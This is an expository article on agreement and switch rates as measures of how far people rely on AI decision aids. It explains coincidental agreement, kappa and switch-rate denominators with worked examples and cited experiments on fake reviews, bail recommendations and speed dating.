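# Agreement and Switch Rates as Measures of Reliance on Decision Aids

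## How advised choices are recorded

The agreement rate and the switch rate measure how much people rely on a decision aid, an AI model or other automated system that recommends one of the categories a person has to choose between. For example, an aid might help a doctor decide whether a scan looks normal, or a loan officer decide whether to approve an application. The agreement rate is the share of all choices that match the aid's recommendation. The switch rate covers only cases where the person's own first answer differed from the recommendation, and is the share of these cases in which the person changed their answer to match it. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction often report both, and the two rates can differ widely for the same people.

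Agreement and switch rates both come from records of single trials. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to identify fake hotel reviews. On each trial, the participant read a review as plain text, classified it as genuine or deceptive, and rated their confidence. The screen then showed a line such as "the AI predicts that the review is fake", and for half of the participants it also highlighted the words that most influenced the prediction. The participant could then change the classification and gave a second confidence rating. Each person judged sixteen reviews, earned 12 cents for every correct decision, and received no feedback during the task.

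Such a trial records four things. The *first answer* is the participant's choice before seeing the advice. The *advice* is the category the aid recommends, and the *final answer* is the choice the participant submits after seeing it. The *ground truth* is the case's true category, which the researchers must know from a source other than the participant or the aid. Fake hotel reviews are popular in this research partly because the ground truth is already known. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) describes a widely used collection of 1,600 one-paragraph reviews of Chicago hotels. Half are genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and half are by paid writers who had seen only the hotel's name and website. The task is also hard enough for advice to matter. In an earlier study, unaided people got at most 62% right, while a fairly simple statistical model got about 87%.

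Researchers can count matches and changes of mind without the ground truth, but they need it to tell whether a change was for the better.

The experimenter largely decides how often the advice is right. The model that Schemmer and colleagues used classified 86% of reviews correctly, but they chose the sixteen reviews so that its advice was wrong on half of them, which gave them enough errors to study. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) gave 234 people the same kind of task with correct advice on 80% of the reviews. In *Dissenting Explanations*, the advice was correct in twelve cases out of twenty. A participant who always responded to advice in the same way would leave a different record in each of these experiments, so rates from one do not carry over directly to another.

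### Sequential and concurrent protocols

The hotel-review trial follows what Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, call the sequential paradigm, in which the user answers, sees the advice, and may then revise. Before the interest in AI, psychologists studying how people take advice from one another called this design the judge-advisor system, with the "judge" as the person who decides. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* traces it to work by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995. Current experiments use almost the same steps. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and predicted again. To check that participants had read the advice, the researchers also asked them to select the features that the AI had highlighted.

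In a concurrent protocol, the advice appears together with the case, and the user gives one answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, showed participants two photographs of faces with the AI's label, "match" or "mismatch", already on the screen. The participant pressed one key to say whether the photographs showed the same person. The record of each trial contains the advice, a final answer and the ground truth, but no first answer. If the participant pressed "match" under a "match" label, we cannot tell from the record whether the label changed the participant's mind or the participant would have pressed the same key without it, as Tejeda and colleagues point out. The second case is called *coincidental agreement*.

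The literature has other names for the two designs. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls them human-first and AI-first workflows.

The argument for the concurrent protocol, despite that ambiguity, is that it is realistic. Tejeda and colleagues note that in many workplaces people see the software's recommendation without first committing to a decision of their own, because showing it at once saves time. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, chose the concurrent setting for the same reason, and add that people may cling to a first guess. Asking for a first answer can therefore change the behaviour being studied, and *Thinking Twice* (2026) treats the request as a nudge toward more reflective judgment.

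Most laboratory experiments still collect a first answer before showing the advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used the sequential protocol and four used the concurrent one, with some using both. That proportion probably overstates how common the sequential protocol is in the whole field, because the review covered only experiments that measured whether reliance was appropriate, and several of the usual measures of appropriate reliance require a first answer.

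Some designs fall between the two. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) lists on-demand advice, which users see only if they ask for it, and delayed advice, which arrives after a wait. In one of the face-matching experiments by Kokje and colleagues, participants who could ask for the AI's label did so on about 27% of trials. The AI had also classified the faces on the other trials, so a researcher can still check whether the participant's answer matched the AI's label, but any match is coincidental because the participant never saw that label.

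Chatbot advice is even harder to record, since a conversation may contain several recommendations or a hedged one. In the experiment in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, the researchers coded the last recommendation in each ChatGPT transcript. Most research has avoided this problem because, as *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) observes, it typically studies a single prediction that the user accepts or overrides.

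### Reliance, trust and accuracy

*Reliance* here means behaviour in which the advice changes or determines the user's choice. Trust is an attitude, and either can occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who may distrust an adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation as mistaken. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention other motives for relying on a system, such as saving time and reducing workload.

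Researchers measure trust with questionnaires. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI". He and colleagues used a standard questionnaire on trust in automation and analysed the answers separately from participants' behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who described themselves as more willing to rely on the system also agreed with its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. This correlation does not cleanly measure the link between attitude and reliance, because agreement includes coincidental matches, which are unrelated to attitude. An earlier study of radiologists, cited in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, separates attitude from reliance more clearly. The radiologists rated identical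 advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label changed neither how much they relied on the advice nor how accurate they were.

Accuracy, the share of final answers that are correct, is a separate measure. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the aid was right on 80% of cases. A participant who copied every label would score 80%, and so would a skilled participant who ignored the labels but was right equally often, although the two would be at opposite extremes of reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues similarly point out that two changes meant to improve decisions, such as adding explanations to the advice, can raise accuracy by the same amount even if one leads people to override the aid more often and the other less often. When the aid is more accurate than its users, getting them to follow it more will raise their scores, whether or not they become better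 at spotting its mistakes. Participants in the experiment by He and colleagues got 64% of their final answers correct, well below the 80% they would have scored by copying the aid.

### Why categories need counts

Most of the older research on advice used numerical estimates, such as the calories in a dish or the distance between two cities. Numbers allow a measure that categories do not, the *weight of advice*:

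weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, illustrate the weight of advice with a person who first estimates 150, receives the advice 163, and settles on 155. This person moved 5 of the 13 units toward the advice, a weight of 0.38. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good.

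When the first answer and the advice differ, a user choosing between two options, such as "genuine" and "fake", can only keep the first answer or switch to the advice. The weight given to the advice on a single trial is therefore 0 or 1, and a graded measure requires counting over many trials. Numerical estimates allow partial shifts, but much of the apparent gradation may still come from averaging. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats a warning by Soll and Larrick that a mean weight can hide a mixture of strategies. An average of 0.3 could come from people who always move 30% of the way to the advice, or from people who adopt it outright three times in ten and otherwise ignore it. Himmelstein and Budescu built their model around this possibility, with separate probabilities for declining the advice, adopting it and compromising, though compromise is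 impossible in a choice between categories.

A second problem with the formula is that the weight is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. This seldom happens with numerical estimates. *Belief Revision and Delusions* excluded 2.33% of answers for this reason, and *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* excluded about 2% of trials. With two categories, however, a user and an aid that are both fairly accurate will initially agree on most trials, so the researcher has to decide how to handle most of the data.

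Confidence ratings capture some effects of advice that categorical choices miss. A participant who keeps the answer "genuine" but drops from 6 to 3 on a seven-point confidence scale has probably taken the advice into account. Counts of matches and switches miss this effect because they reflect advice only when it changes the decision.

### A running example

The calculations in later sections use the following invented record. One user works through 100 two-option trials under the sequential protocol. The aid is right on 80 of them, and the user's first answer is right on 70. Their errors are independent, meaning that the user is equally likely to be wrong whether the aid is right or wrong. Both are therefore right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of trials, and the other combinations can be calculated in the same way.

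| First answer | Advice | Trials | User switches to the advice | User keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | already the same | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | already the same | 6 |

With only two options, the user and the aid give the same answer whenever both are wrong. They therefore initially agree on 62 trials (56 where both are right and 6 where both are wrong) and disagree on 38.

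The example is simplified in two ways. In practice, a person's errors tend to overlap with a model's, because a case that is hard for a person is often hard for a model too. Steyvers and Kumar criticise experiments with simulated aids for leaving this out. More overlap would move cases from the middle rows of the table to the top and bottom rows. The user in the example also never abandons an answer that the aid has confirmed. People occasionally do, but Tejeda and colleagues make the same assumption in their model of how users take advice.

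Researchers can get different estimates of reliance from such a table, chiefly because they treat the 62 initial agreements differently. A count of matches includes all 62, while a count of switches covers only the other 38 trials. The choice also affects results in real data. In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants' final answers matched the advice on 66% of trials on average, but participants adopted the advice on only 31% of the trials where they had first answered differently. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* codes matching the advice and revising toward it as separate variables, and uses the term "behavioral reliance" for matching.

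## The agreement rate and why it rises without reliance

The agreement rate is a simple fraction:

agreement rate = final answers that equal the advice / all final answers

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on how overestimating their own ability affects people's use of advice, gives this formula for the "agreement fraction". Raees and Papangelis found the measure in eight of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Some of the matches it counts are coincidental, and the accuracies of the user and the aid give a first estimate of how many.

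### Two sources of agreement

Suppose a task has two options. The user's first answer is right with probability h, the aid is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. Both are right with probability ha. Both are wrong with probability (1 − h)(1 − a), and then they match as well. (With three or more options two wrong answers can differ, so coincidence is rarer.) The sum is the rate of coincidental agreement, C:

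C = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) use the same expression for the expected overlap between any two observers who respond independently. They wanted to know whether people and image-recognition networks make the same mistakes.

Now the advice appears. As in the running example, assume that the user keeps any answer the aid has confirmed, and switches on a share s of the disagreements. Disagreements make up 1 − C of the trials, so

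agreement rate = C + (1 − C)s

Only the second term depends on what the user does with the advice, and the first can easily outweigh it. If a user and an aid are each right 90% of the time and the user ignores the aid completely, they still agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of trials. A user and an aid who are each right 60% of the time initially agree on 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of trials. If this user switches on half of the remaining 48%, the agreement rate rises to 76%, still six points below that of the user who ignored the aid. The less accurate user would have to switch on 62.5% of disagreements to reach 82%.

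In the running example, the user's initial answer matched the advice in 62 cases, and the user switched to match it in 19 more, which gives an agreement rate of 81%. More than three quarters of those matches existed before the user saw the advice.

The formula for C has another form that makes its behaviour easier to see:

C = ½ + 2(h − ½)(a − ½)

If either party is right only half the time, C is 50% however accurate the other is. If both do better than that, any improvement in either raises C. So agreement will rise when an employer trains the users or installs a better aid, even if the users treat the advice exactly as before. Giving people more time can have the same effect. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, asked people two-option questions about images, without advice. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards got 66.9% right, while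 people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. If an aid were right on 80% of such questions, the first group's answers would match the aid's on about 60% of trials and the second group's on about 69%.

High accuracy also narrows the range over which the agreement rate can vary with reliance. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with human observers, shows that two independent observers who are each 95% accurate agree 90.5% of the time. If a user and a decision aid are each that accurate, agreement is only 9.5 points higher when the user always follows the advice than when the user never looks at it. For the pair who are each right 60% of the time, the difference is 48 points. A two-point rise in agreement could therefore reflect a large change in behaviour in one experiment and a trivial one in another.

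A court trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured coincidental agreement directly. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment, which turns a defendant's age and criminal history into a recommendation about bail. The recommendation is either cash bail or a "signature bond", which means release without a deposit. The software produced a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it only in a randomly chosen subset. In the 943 cases where the judge did not see it, the decision matched the recommendation 69.9% of the time. In the 948 cases where the judge did see it, the figure was 75.5%. Anyone who had only the second group's records might have taken 75.5% for heavy reliance, yet the recommendation had added 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0. (A comparison of this kind can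 also stand in for missing first answers, which is how *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses it.)

### When both make the same mistakes

The formula for C assumes independent errors, and that assumption usually makes coincidental agreement look smaller than it is. Suppose the user and the aid tend to fail on the same cases. With their accuracies fixed, every extra trial on which both are right comes with an extra trial on which both are wrong, so the correction enters twice:

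C = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a) + 2r√(h(1 − h)a(1 − a))

Here r is the correlation between the user being right and the aid being right, and r multiplied by the square root is the covariance between the two. In the running example, a correlation of 0.3 would raise initial agreement by 11 points, from 62% to 73%. If the user still switched on half of the disagreements, final agreement would be about 86.5% instead of 81%, with no change in how the user responds to contrary advice.

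A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to detect synthetic images, and the correlations between people's correctness and each model's ranged from 0.26 to 0.34. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a correlation of 0.41 on 3,957 questions typical of overseeing AI systems. They compared the most common answer among three human raters, who had no help from a model, with the answer of the model Sonnet. The raters were right on 62.5% of the questions and the model on 65.3%. Only the raters were right on 12.7%, and only the model on 15.5%, so both were right or both were wrong on about 72%. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been 54%. Both being wrong doesn't always mean giving the same answer, since some questions allow several wrong answers. On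 a two-option task, though, it does, and the extra 18 points would all be coincidental agreement.

The overlap between people's errors and a model's varies too much for a standard correction. Geirhos and colleagues found almost no overlap between people and the image-recognition networks of the time on line drawings and on images whose shape suggested one object and texture another. Kang and colleagues compared the model SigLIP with the majority answer of people who had only glimpsed each image. If the model's errors had fallen at random, the two would have differed on about 430 of 960 questions, but they differed on about 370. This raises agreement from 55% to 61%.

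Accuracies alone are little help in predicting where in the possible range a given pair's agreement rate will fall. A user who is right 70% of the time and an aid that is right 80% of the time could agree on as few as 50% of trials, if they never erred together, or as many as 90%, if the user erred whenever the aid did.

It is also hard to build an aid that makes different errors from people. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that the errors of people and language models in numerical forecasts were positively correlated. The paper also tested prompts that told the model to correct for human error, reason unconventionally or use different information, but the correlation stayed positive in all but one case.

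### Lopsided categories

Coincidental agreement can be high even if neither party knows anything about the cases. Suppose 90% of scans are normal and neither the user nor the aid can read a scan. Each answers "normal" at random 90% of the time. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of scans, the same figure as for the two experts above.

Each of these guessers is also right 82% of the time. If their errors were independent overall, the formula would give agreement of only about 70%. The other 12 percentage points arise because both are usually right on normal scans and usually wrong on abnormal ones. Unequal categories are thus one cause of correlated errors, even when the guessers share no insight and no difficulty with particular scans.

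Habits can also lower the agreement between a person and a decision aid. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report in *Triage Score* a trial of the same risk score in four Utah counties, where judges made the first bail decision from paper files. Without the recommendation, the judges imposed cash bail in about 82% of cases, while the score recommended release without cash bail in 66%. Their decisions matched the recommendations only 42.3% of the time, less often than a coin toss would. When judges saw the recommendation, agreement rose to 48.3%.

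The rise of 6.0 points is close to the 5.6 points in Wisconsin. But when judges saw the advice, the agreement rates were 27 points apart, at 48.3% compared with 75.5% in Wisconsin. Someone who compared only those two rates would conclude that the score influenced judges far more in Wisconsin, even though most of the difference was already present in cases where judges hadn't seen a recommendation.

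### Cohen's kappa

Researchers who compare two raters have long known that some agreement comes from chance, and the usual correction is a statistic called Cohen's kappa. If A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and 1 means perfect agreement. E is calculated from how often each party uses each label. For instance, if both answer "normal" on 90% of scans, E is 82%.

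In *Assessing appropriate reliance*, Fregosi, Campagner and colleagues note that most existing measures count agreement between people and AI, and argue for measures that go beyond the effect of chance on that agreement. Kappa, which seems a natural candidate, correctly gives the two guessers a score of 0 despite their 82% agreement, but it does much worse with the two experts. If the two categories are equally common and both parties use them equally often, E is 50%, and a user who ignores the aid gets a kappa of (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64.

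| User | Disagreements switched | Agreement | Expected from labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User and aid both 90% accurate, equal categories | None | 82% | 50% | 0.64 |
| User and aid both 60% accurate, equal categories | Half | 76% | 50% | 0.52 |
| User and aid both guess "normal" nine times in ten | None | 82% | 82% | 0 |

Kappa still ranks the first two users backwards, because with equally common labels it reduces to 2A − 1, which keeps users in the same order as A. For a user who ignores the aid, it also equals (2h − 1)(2a − 1), the product of the two parties' accuracies, each rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1. Kappa removes the matches that label frequencies would produce but keeps those that occur because both parties know the answer. This is reasonable when comparing raters, its usual use, because researchers hope that two competent people will reach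 the same judgment, but those matches are the main ones that a study of reliance needs to remove.

The court data show the same problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts for Dane County give a kappa of 0.30 for cases in which the judge never saw the recommendation and 0.43 for cases in which the judge did. For Utah judges who didn't have the recommendation, kappa is about 0.04. Because kappa without the advice differs so much between the two courts, a kappa of, say, 0.35 would be hard to interpret without knowing which court it came from.

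A second version of kappa, which Geirhos and colleagues call error consistency, applies the correction to whether answers are right or wrong instead of to the labels. Its E is ha + (1 − h)(1 − a), the overlap expected from the two accuracies, so the expert who ignores the aid correctly scores 0. Computing it requires the ground truth, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that it is undefined when both parties are perfect, since there are no errors to compare. It also treats overlapping errors as a response to the advice, so the unassisted raters in the data of Shi and colleagues would score about 0.39 for "reliance" on a model whose answers they had not seen.

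The remaining step is to replace the estimate of chance agreement with the initial agreement itself. Solving the earlier equation for s gives

s = (A − C) / (1 − C)

This has the same form as kappa, with C in place of E. In the running example it is (0.81 − 0.62) / 0.38 = 50%, the share of disagreements on which the user switched. The correction works even if the errors overlap or the categories are unbalanced, because C includes every match that existed beforehand, whatever its cause. But it requires the user's first answer or a good substitute for it.

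### What users say about their matches

Researchers can ask users whether a match involved any reliance. Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, did this after every trial. Their 112 participants read a short profile from US census data and predicted whether the person earned more than $100,000 a year, a threshold adjusted for inflation. They then saw a model's prediction, in some groups with confidence figures or explanations, and gave a final answer. After that, they rated their agreement with the statement "I relied on the model to reach my final prediction" from 1 to 7.

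In 29% of the trials on which user and model agreed, the reliance rating was below 3. Papantonis and Belle conclude that participants reached these answers mainly through their own intuition, and that switching is the stronger sign of reliance. In support, they report that reliance ratings were about 33% higher on trials where participants switched than on the others.

The 29% is probably well below the true share of coincidental matches. The researchers chose the profiles so that the model was right on 75% of them, and participants did about as well before seeing its predictions. If the two made errors independently, they would have agreed on 62.5% of trials before participants saw the prediction. Participants then switched on 34% to 50% of disagreements, depending on the group, which should bring final agreement to between 75% and 81%. On these figures, participants had already given the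 model's answer in roughly four out of five final matches before they saw its prediction.

Many participants must therefore have given middling or high reliance ratings to answers they had already chosen. Perhaps the model's confirmation reassured them when they were unsure, and they counted that as relying on it. They may also have misremembered how they reached the answer, or used the scale loosely. The ratings cannot distinguish between these possibilities. They do show that users think a good part of their agreement owed little to the model, and that the model's agreement may still have mattered to users when it did not change their answer.

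### Agreement read as trust

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) is an early example of using agreement to measure trust. Lai and Tan used the fake hotel reviews described earlier and defined "trust" as the percentage of reviews on which people followed the model's prediction. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews with the prediction already on the screen. Because participants gave no answer before seeing the prediction, "followed" can only mean that their answer matched it.

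The model was 87% accurate. People who saw only the reviews got 51.1% right, barely better than guessing. Among those who also saw the model's label, "trust" was 64.4%, and it rose to 79.6% when the screen also showed that the model was about 87% accurate.

Reading agreement as reliance is safer than usual in this experiment because the participants were so poor at the task. With h at 51.1%, independent errors would produce about 51% agreement by coincidence, and the model's high accuracy hardly affects that figure. Because the participants' and the model's accuracies differ by 36 points, their answers must differ on at least 36% of reviews. Coincidence therefore cannot account for more than about 64% agreement, even if their errors overlap as much as possible. The 79.6% agreement rate is far above that ceiling. The 64.4% rate is only just above it, although it is about 14 points above the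 more plausible figure of 51%.

If participants could also detect fake reviews with 87% accuracy, they would agree with the model on about 77% of reviews without seeing its advice. "Trust" of 79.6% would then be only two points higher than if they had ignored the model. Lai and Tan could have estimated this baseline from their unaided group, but their measure of trust did not use it.

Lai and Tan also split the agreement rate by whether the model was right. With the accuracy statement on the screen, people matched 81.1% of its correct predictions and 69.8% of its incorrect ones. The researchers took this as a sign that people can to some extent tell when the model is wrong. Such a gap can also appear without reliance, because someone who ignores the model still matches its correct predictions when their own answer is right and its incorrect ones when their own answer is wrong. An expert with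 90% accuracy would seem to "trust" 90% of the correct predictions and 10% of the incorrect ones without looking at any of them. For people with 51.1% accuracy, the gap would be only about two points, so the observed gap of 11 points does suggest some ability to tell good predictions from bad.

### The case for counting matches

Calculating the agreement rate requires neither a first answer nor the ground truth, both of which are often missing outside the laboratory. If a judge imposes cash bail, for example, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have returned to court after release without it, so for many decisions the record cannot show whether the judge or the recommendation was right. The court can still count how often its decisions match the recommendations, as can any organisation that stores the advice alongside the final decision.

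The agreement rate also sets an upper limit on how often advice draws users to the option it recommends, because every such trial ends in a match. If users keep the answers the aid has confirmed, the switch rate cannot exceed the agreement rate either. Agreement of 30% would therefore rule out heavy reliance, whereas agreement of 81% is compatible with heavy reliance or with none. The limit also covers users who would have changed their answer if the aid had not confirmed it. It does not cover users who dislike the advice and choose the opposite because of it.

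The agreement rate and the aid's accuracy together also limit how good the final decisions can be. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an aid that is right on 66.7% of cases and people who follow it on 66.7%. Every final answer is correct if they overrule the aid only when it is wrong, but only a third are correct if they overrule it only when it is right. The range of possible accuracy narrows as agreement rises. With an aid that is 80% accurate and agreement of 95%, final accuracy must lie between 75% and 85%, whether people relied on the aid or reached the same answers by themselves. A manager who cares only about the quality of the decisions may therefore not need to know whether people relied on the aid.

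Agreement is most informative when a researcher compares randomly assigned groups who judge the same cases with the same aid, since their coincidental agreement should then be the same. The two conditions in Lai and Tan's experiment differed only in the accuracy statement, so the 15-point difference in agreement is a fair estimate of the statement's effect. Lai and Tan then tested false statements. Telling people that the model was 50% accurate, no better than chance, still raised agreement from 64.4% to 74.5%. When the screen added that this meant 5 correct answers out of 10, agreement was only 66.8%.

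Even with random assignment, a change to the advice can alter people's own judgment of the case. In one of Lai and Tan's conditions, people saw the model's predicted label along with shading on the words that weighed most in the prediction, and agreement reached 78.7%. But the shading alone, without the label, raised people's accuracy from 51.1% to 57.6%. That would raise coincidental agreement by about five points, so a small part of the apparent gain in "trust" may have come from people reading the reviews better.

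Comparing agreement rates between different sets of cases is even riskier. In *More Isn't Always Better*, people who received advice from three AIs had agreement rates of 0.91 to 0.97 on trials where the AIs concurred, and 0.67 to 0.73 where they did not. People also switched more often when the AIs concurred, so the consensus did influence them. But if AIs tend to concur on easy cases, some of the gap in agreement would have existed before anyone saw the advice, because people would already have matched the AIs more often on those cases.

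## The switch rate: changes after initial disagreement

The switch rate leaves out every trial on which the user had already given the aid's answer:

switch rate = trials on which the user first differed from the advice and then adopted it / all trials on which the user first differed from the advice

In the running example, the switch rate is 19 of 38 trials, or 50%. A user who ignored the aid would have a switch rate of 0% but an agreement rate of 62%.

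The switch rate counts only cases of initial disagreement because advice cannot have caused a match that existed before it appeared. Some users who switch would have changed their minds on a second look anyway, but the advice is usually the only new information they received.

The earlier equation for the agreement rate, which assumes that users keep every answer the aid has confirmed, also links the two rates:

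1 − agreement rate = initial disagreement × (1 − switch rate)

Papers use different denominators for the switch rate. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only trials on which the user's first decision differed from the AI's prediction. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines the "switching rate" as the probability that assistance changes a worker's decision, out of all decisions. In the running example, that rate is 19%, equal to the percentage-point rise in agreement after the advice. Even a user who always followed the aid would have a switching rate of only 38% under this definition.

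When a paper reports both agreement and switch rates but describes the switch rate's denominator loosely, readers can often infer the denominator from the numbers. *More Isn't Always Better* describes its switch fraction as the proportion of cases in which participants changed their first answer to match the AI's. On one task, when five AIs all gave the same advice, agreement was 99% and switching was 88%. If the 88% were a share of all trials, participants would have initially agreed with the advice only 11% of the time. That is not credible for people who got about 64% of cases right by themselves, so the denominator must be initial disagreements.

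### Speed dates and stated accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) defined both the agreement fraction and the switch fraction in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. They wanted to test whether people follow a model more when told it is accurate. Their first experiment had 1,994 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks.

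Each participant considered forty real speed dates. For each date, they saw one dater's age, field of study, priorities in a partner, and ratings of the other person on qualities such as sincerity and ambition. They predicted whether the dater wanted to see that person again, saw the model's yes-or-no prediction, and could then revise their own.

Some participants read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and others read nothing about its accuracy. These statements were all true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies. All four models made identical predictions on the forty dates. Every group judged the same cases with the same advice, so coincidental agreement should have been about equal across groups. After twenty dates, participants saw their own score so far and the model's score, which was 80% for everyone. Half the participants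 also earned ten cents for each correct final prediction, but the payment had no detectable effect on either rate.

Before the feedback, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally followed it more than other participants did. Every group's average agreement rate was between 73% and 89%, and its average switch rate was between 20% and 60%. Yin and colleagues measured the effect of the accuracy statement with eta squared, the share of the variation between participants that the statement accounts for.

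| | Agreement rate | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 0.036 | 0.061 |
| After feedback | 0.007 | 0.014 |

The statement had much less effect once people had seen the model at work, but both before and after, it explained more of the variation in switching than in agreement. In pairwise comparisons of the ten groups after the feedback, five pairs differed reliably in switching and none did in agreement.

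The two eta squared values differ because participants initially disagreed with the model at different rates. The agreement rate's narrower range does not explain the difference, because eta squared does not depend on range. If everyone had started with the same amount of disagreement, the agreement rate would have been a rescaled version of the switch rate, and the two values would have been equal. Suppose one participant initially disagrees with the model on 6 of 20 dates and another on 10, and both switch half the time. Their agreement rates are 85% and 75%. This ten-point gap comes entirely from their first answers, and such variation partly hides the effect of the accuracy statement. The switch rate is also noisy, because in this example it is based on only 6 trials for one participant and 10 for the other, but it still gave the clearer result in the study.

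A second experiment, with 757 participants, tested whether the stated accuracy still affected reliance when the model did much better or worse than 80% in the first half. Among people who saw the model get everything right, those who had read "90%" still followed it more than those who had read "60%", on both measures. Among people who saw it score 55%, the stated accuracy no longer had a detectable effect on either measure. The experiment could not isolate the effect of the observed score, because the accurate and inaccurate versions of the model required different sets of dates.

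The third experiment solved this problem. Its 1,042 participants read that the model was either 50% or 90% accurate, then saw it score 55%, 80% or 100% on the first twenty dates. For the last twenty, everyone saw the same dates and predictions. On these dates, the observed score affected how much people followed the model, whichever accuracy they had read. Among those who had read "50%", the p-value was 0.032 for agreement and 0.0000000034 for switching. If the observed score had no effect, differences this large would occur by chance in about one experiment in thirty for agreement and fewer than one in a hundred million for switching.

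The switch rate was not always the more sensitive measure. In the first experiment, people followed the model more after the feedback. The rise in agreement was statistically significant in all ten groups, but the rise in switching was significant in only seven. People's first answers may have moved closer to the model's after they had seen twenty of its predictions, which would raise agreement without any extra switching. The difference could also be because each switch rate was based on fewer trials.

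Yin and colleagues called both rates measures of trust, and their participants' own ratings of trust followed a similar pattern. Papantonis and Belle object to that label. In their study, ratings of trust were only 5.5% higher on trials where participants switched than on other trials, while ratings of reliance were 33% higher.

### When the two rates move together

With the same cases, the same aid and similar users, initial disagreement is fixed, so the agreement rate and the switch rate must rise and fall together. In the running example, users initially disagree with the aid on 38% of trials, so each ten-point increase in the switch rate adds 3.8 points to the agreement rate. A user who switched on 70% of disagreements instead of 50% would end with agreement of about 89% instead of 81%.

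*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports the three shares of trials needed to calculate both rates. Participants agreed with the AI both before and after seeing its advice on 69.1% of trials, moved from disagreement to agreement on 19.1%, and ended in disagreement on 11.9%. The agreement rate was therefore about 88% and the switch rate about 62%. Nearly four in five of the final matches existed before participants saw the advice.

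The agreement and switch rates can move in opposite directions if initial disagreement changes. Suppose training raises the accuracy of the user in the running example from 70% to 90%, and the user's greater confidence lowers the switch rate from 50% to 40%. The user and the aid now initially disagree on 26% of trials, so the agreement rate is 1 − 0.26 × 0.6, or about 84%, which is three points higher than before the training.

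The two rates can also diverge when initial disagreement stays the same overall but the extra switching happens mainly on cases where disagreement is rare. This may have happened in a small experiment reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020). Participants saw profiles from the 1994 US census and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. After twenty practice cases with feedback, they judged forty more. For each one, they made their own prediction, saw the model's, and chose which to submit. They earned five cents for a correct answer and lost two for a wrong one.

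Zhang and colleagues wanted people and the model to be closer in ability than in Lai and Tan's study of fake reviews. The model was about 84% accurate on ordinary cases, but the researchers deliberately included many cases where its confidence was low, which reduced its accuracy to 75%. Unaided participants got 65% right.

Three groups received different information. One saw only the model's prediction. Another also saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was correct on similar people. A third saw a chart of how much each attribute, such as age or occupation, had contributed to the prediction. The type of information affected the switch rate (p = 0.028) but had no detectable effect on the agreement rate (p = 0.537). The confidence group switched more than either of the others.

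Each group had only nine people, so one or two unusual participants could have changed either result. For a separate experiment, the researchers also recruited the group that saw the chart, then compared it with groups they had already tested. Finding an effect on one measure but not the other does not show that the two effects differ. Yin and colleagues' larger samples are much better evidence that the switch rate can reveal differences that the agreement rate obscures.

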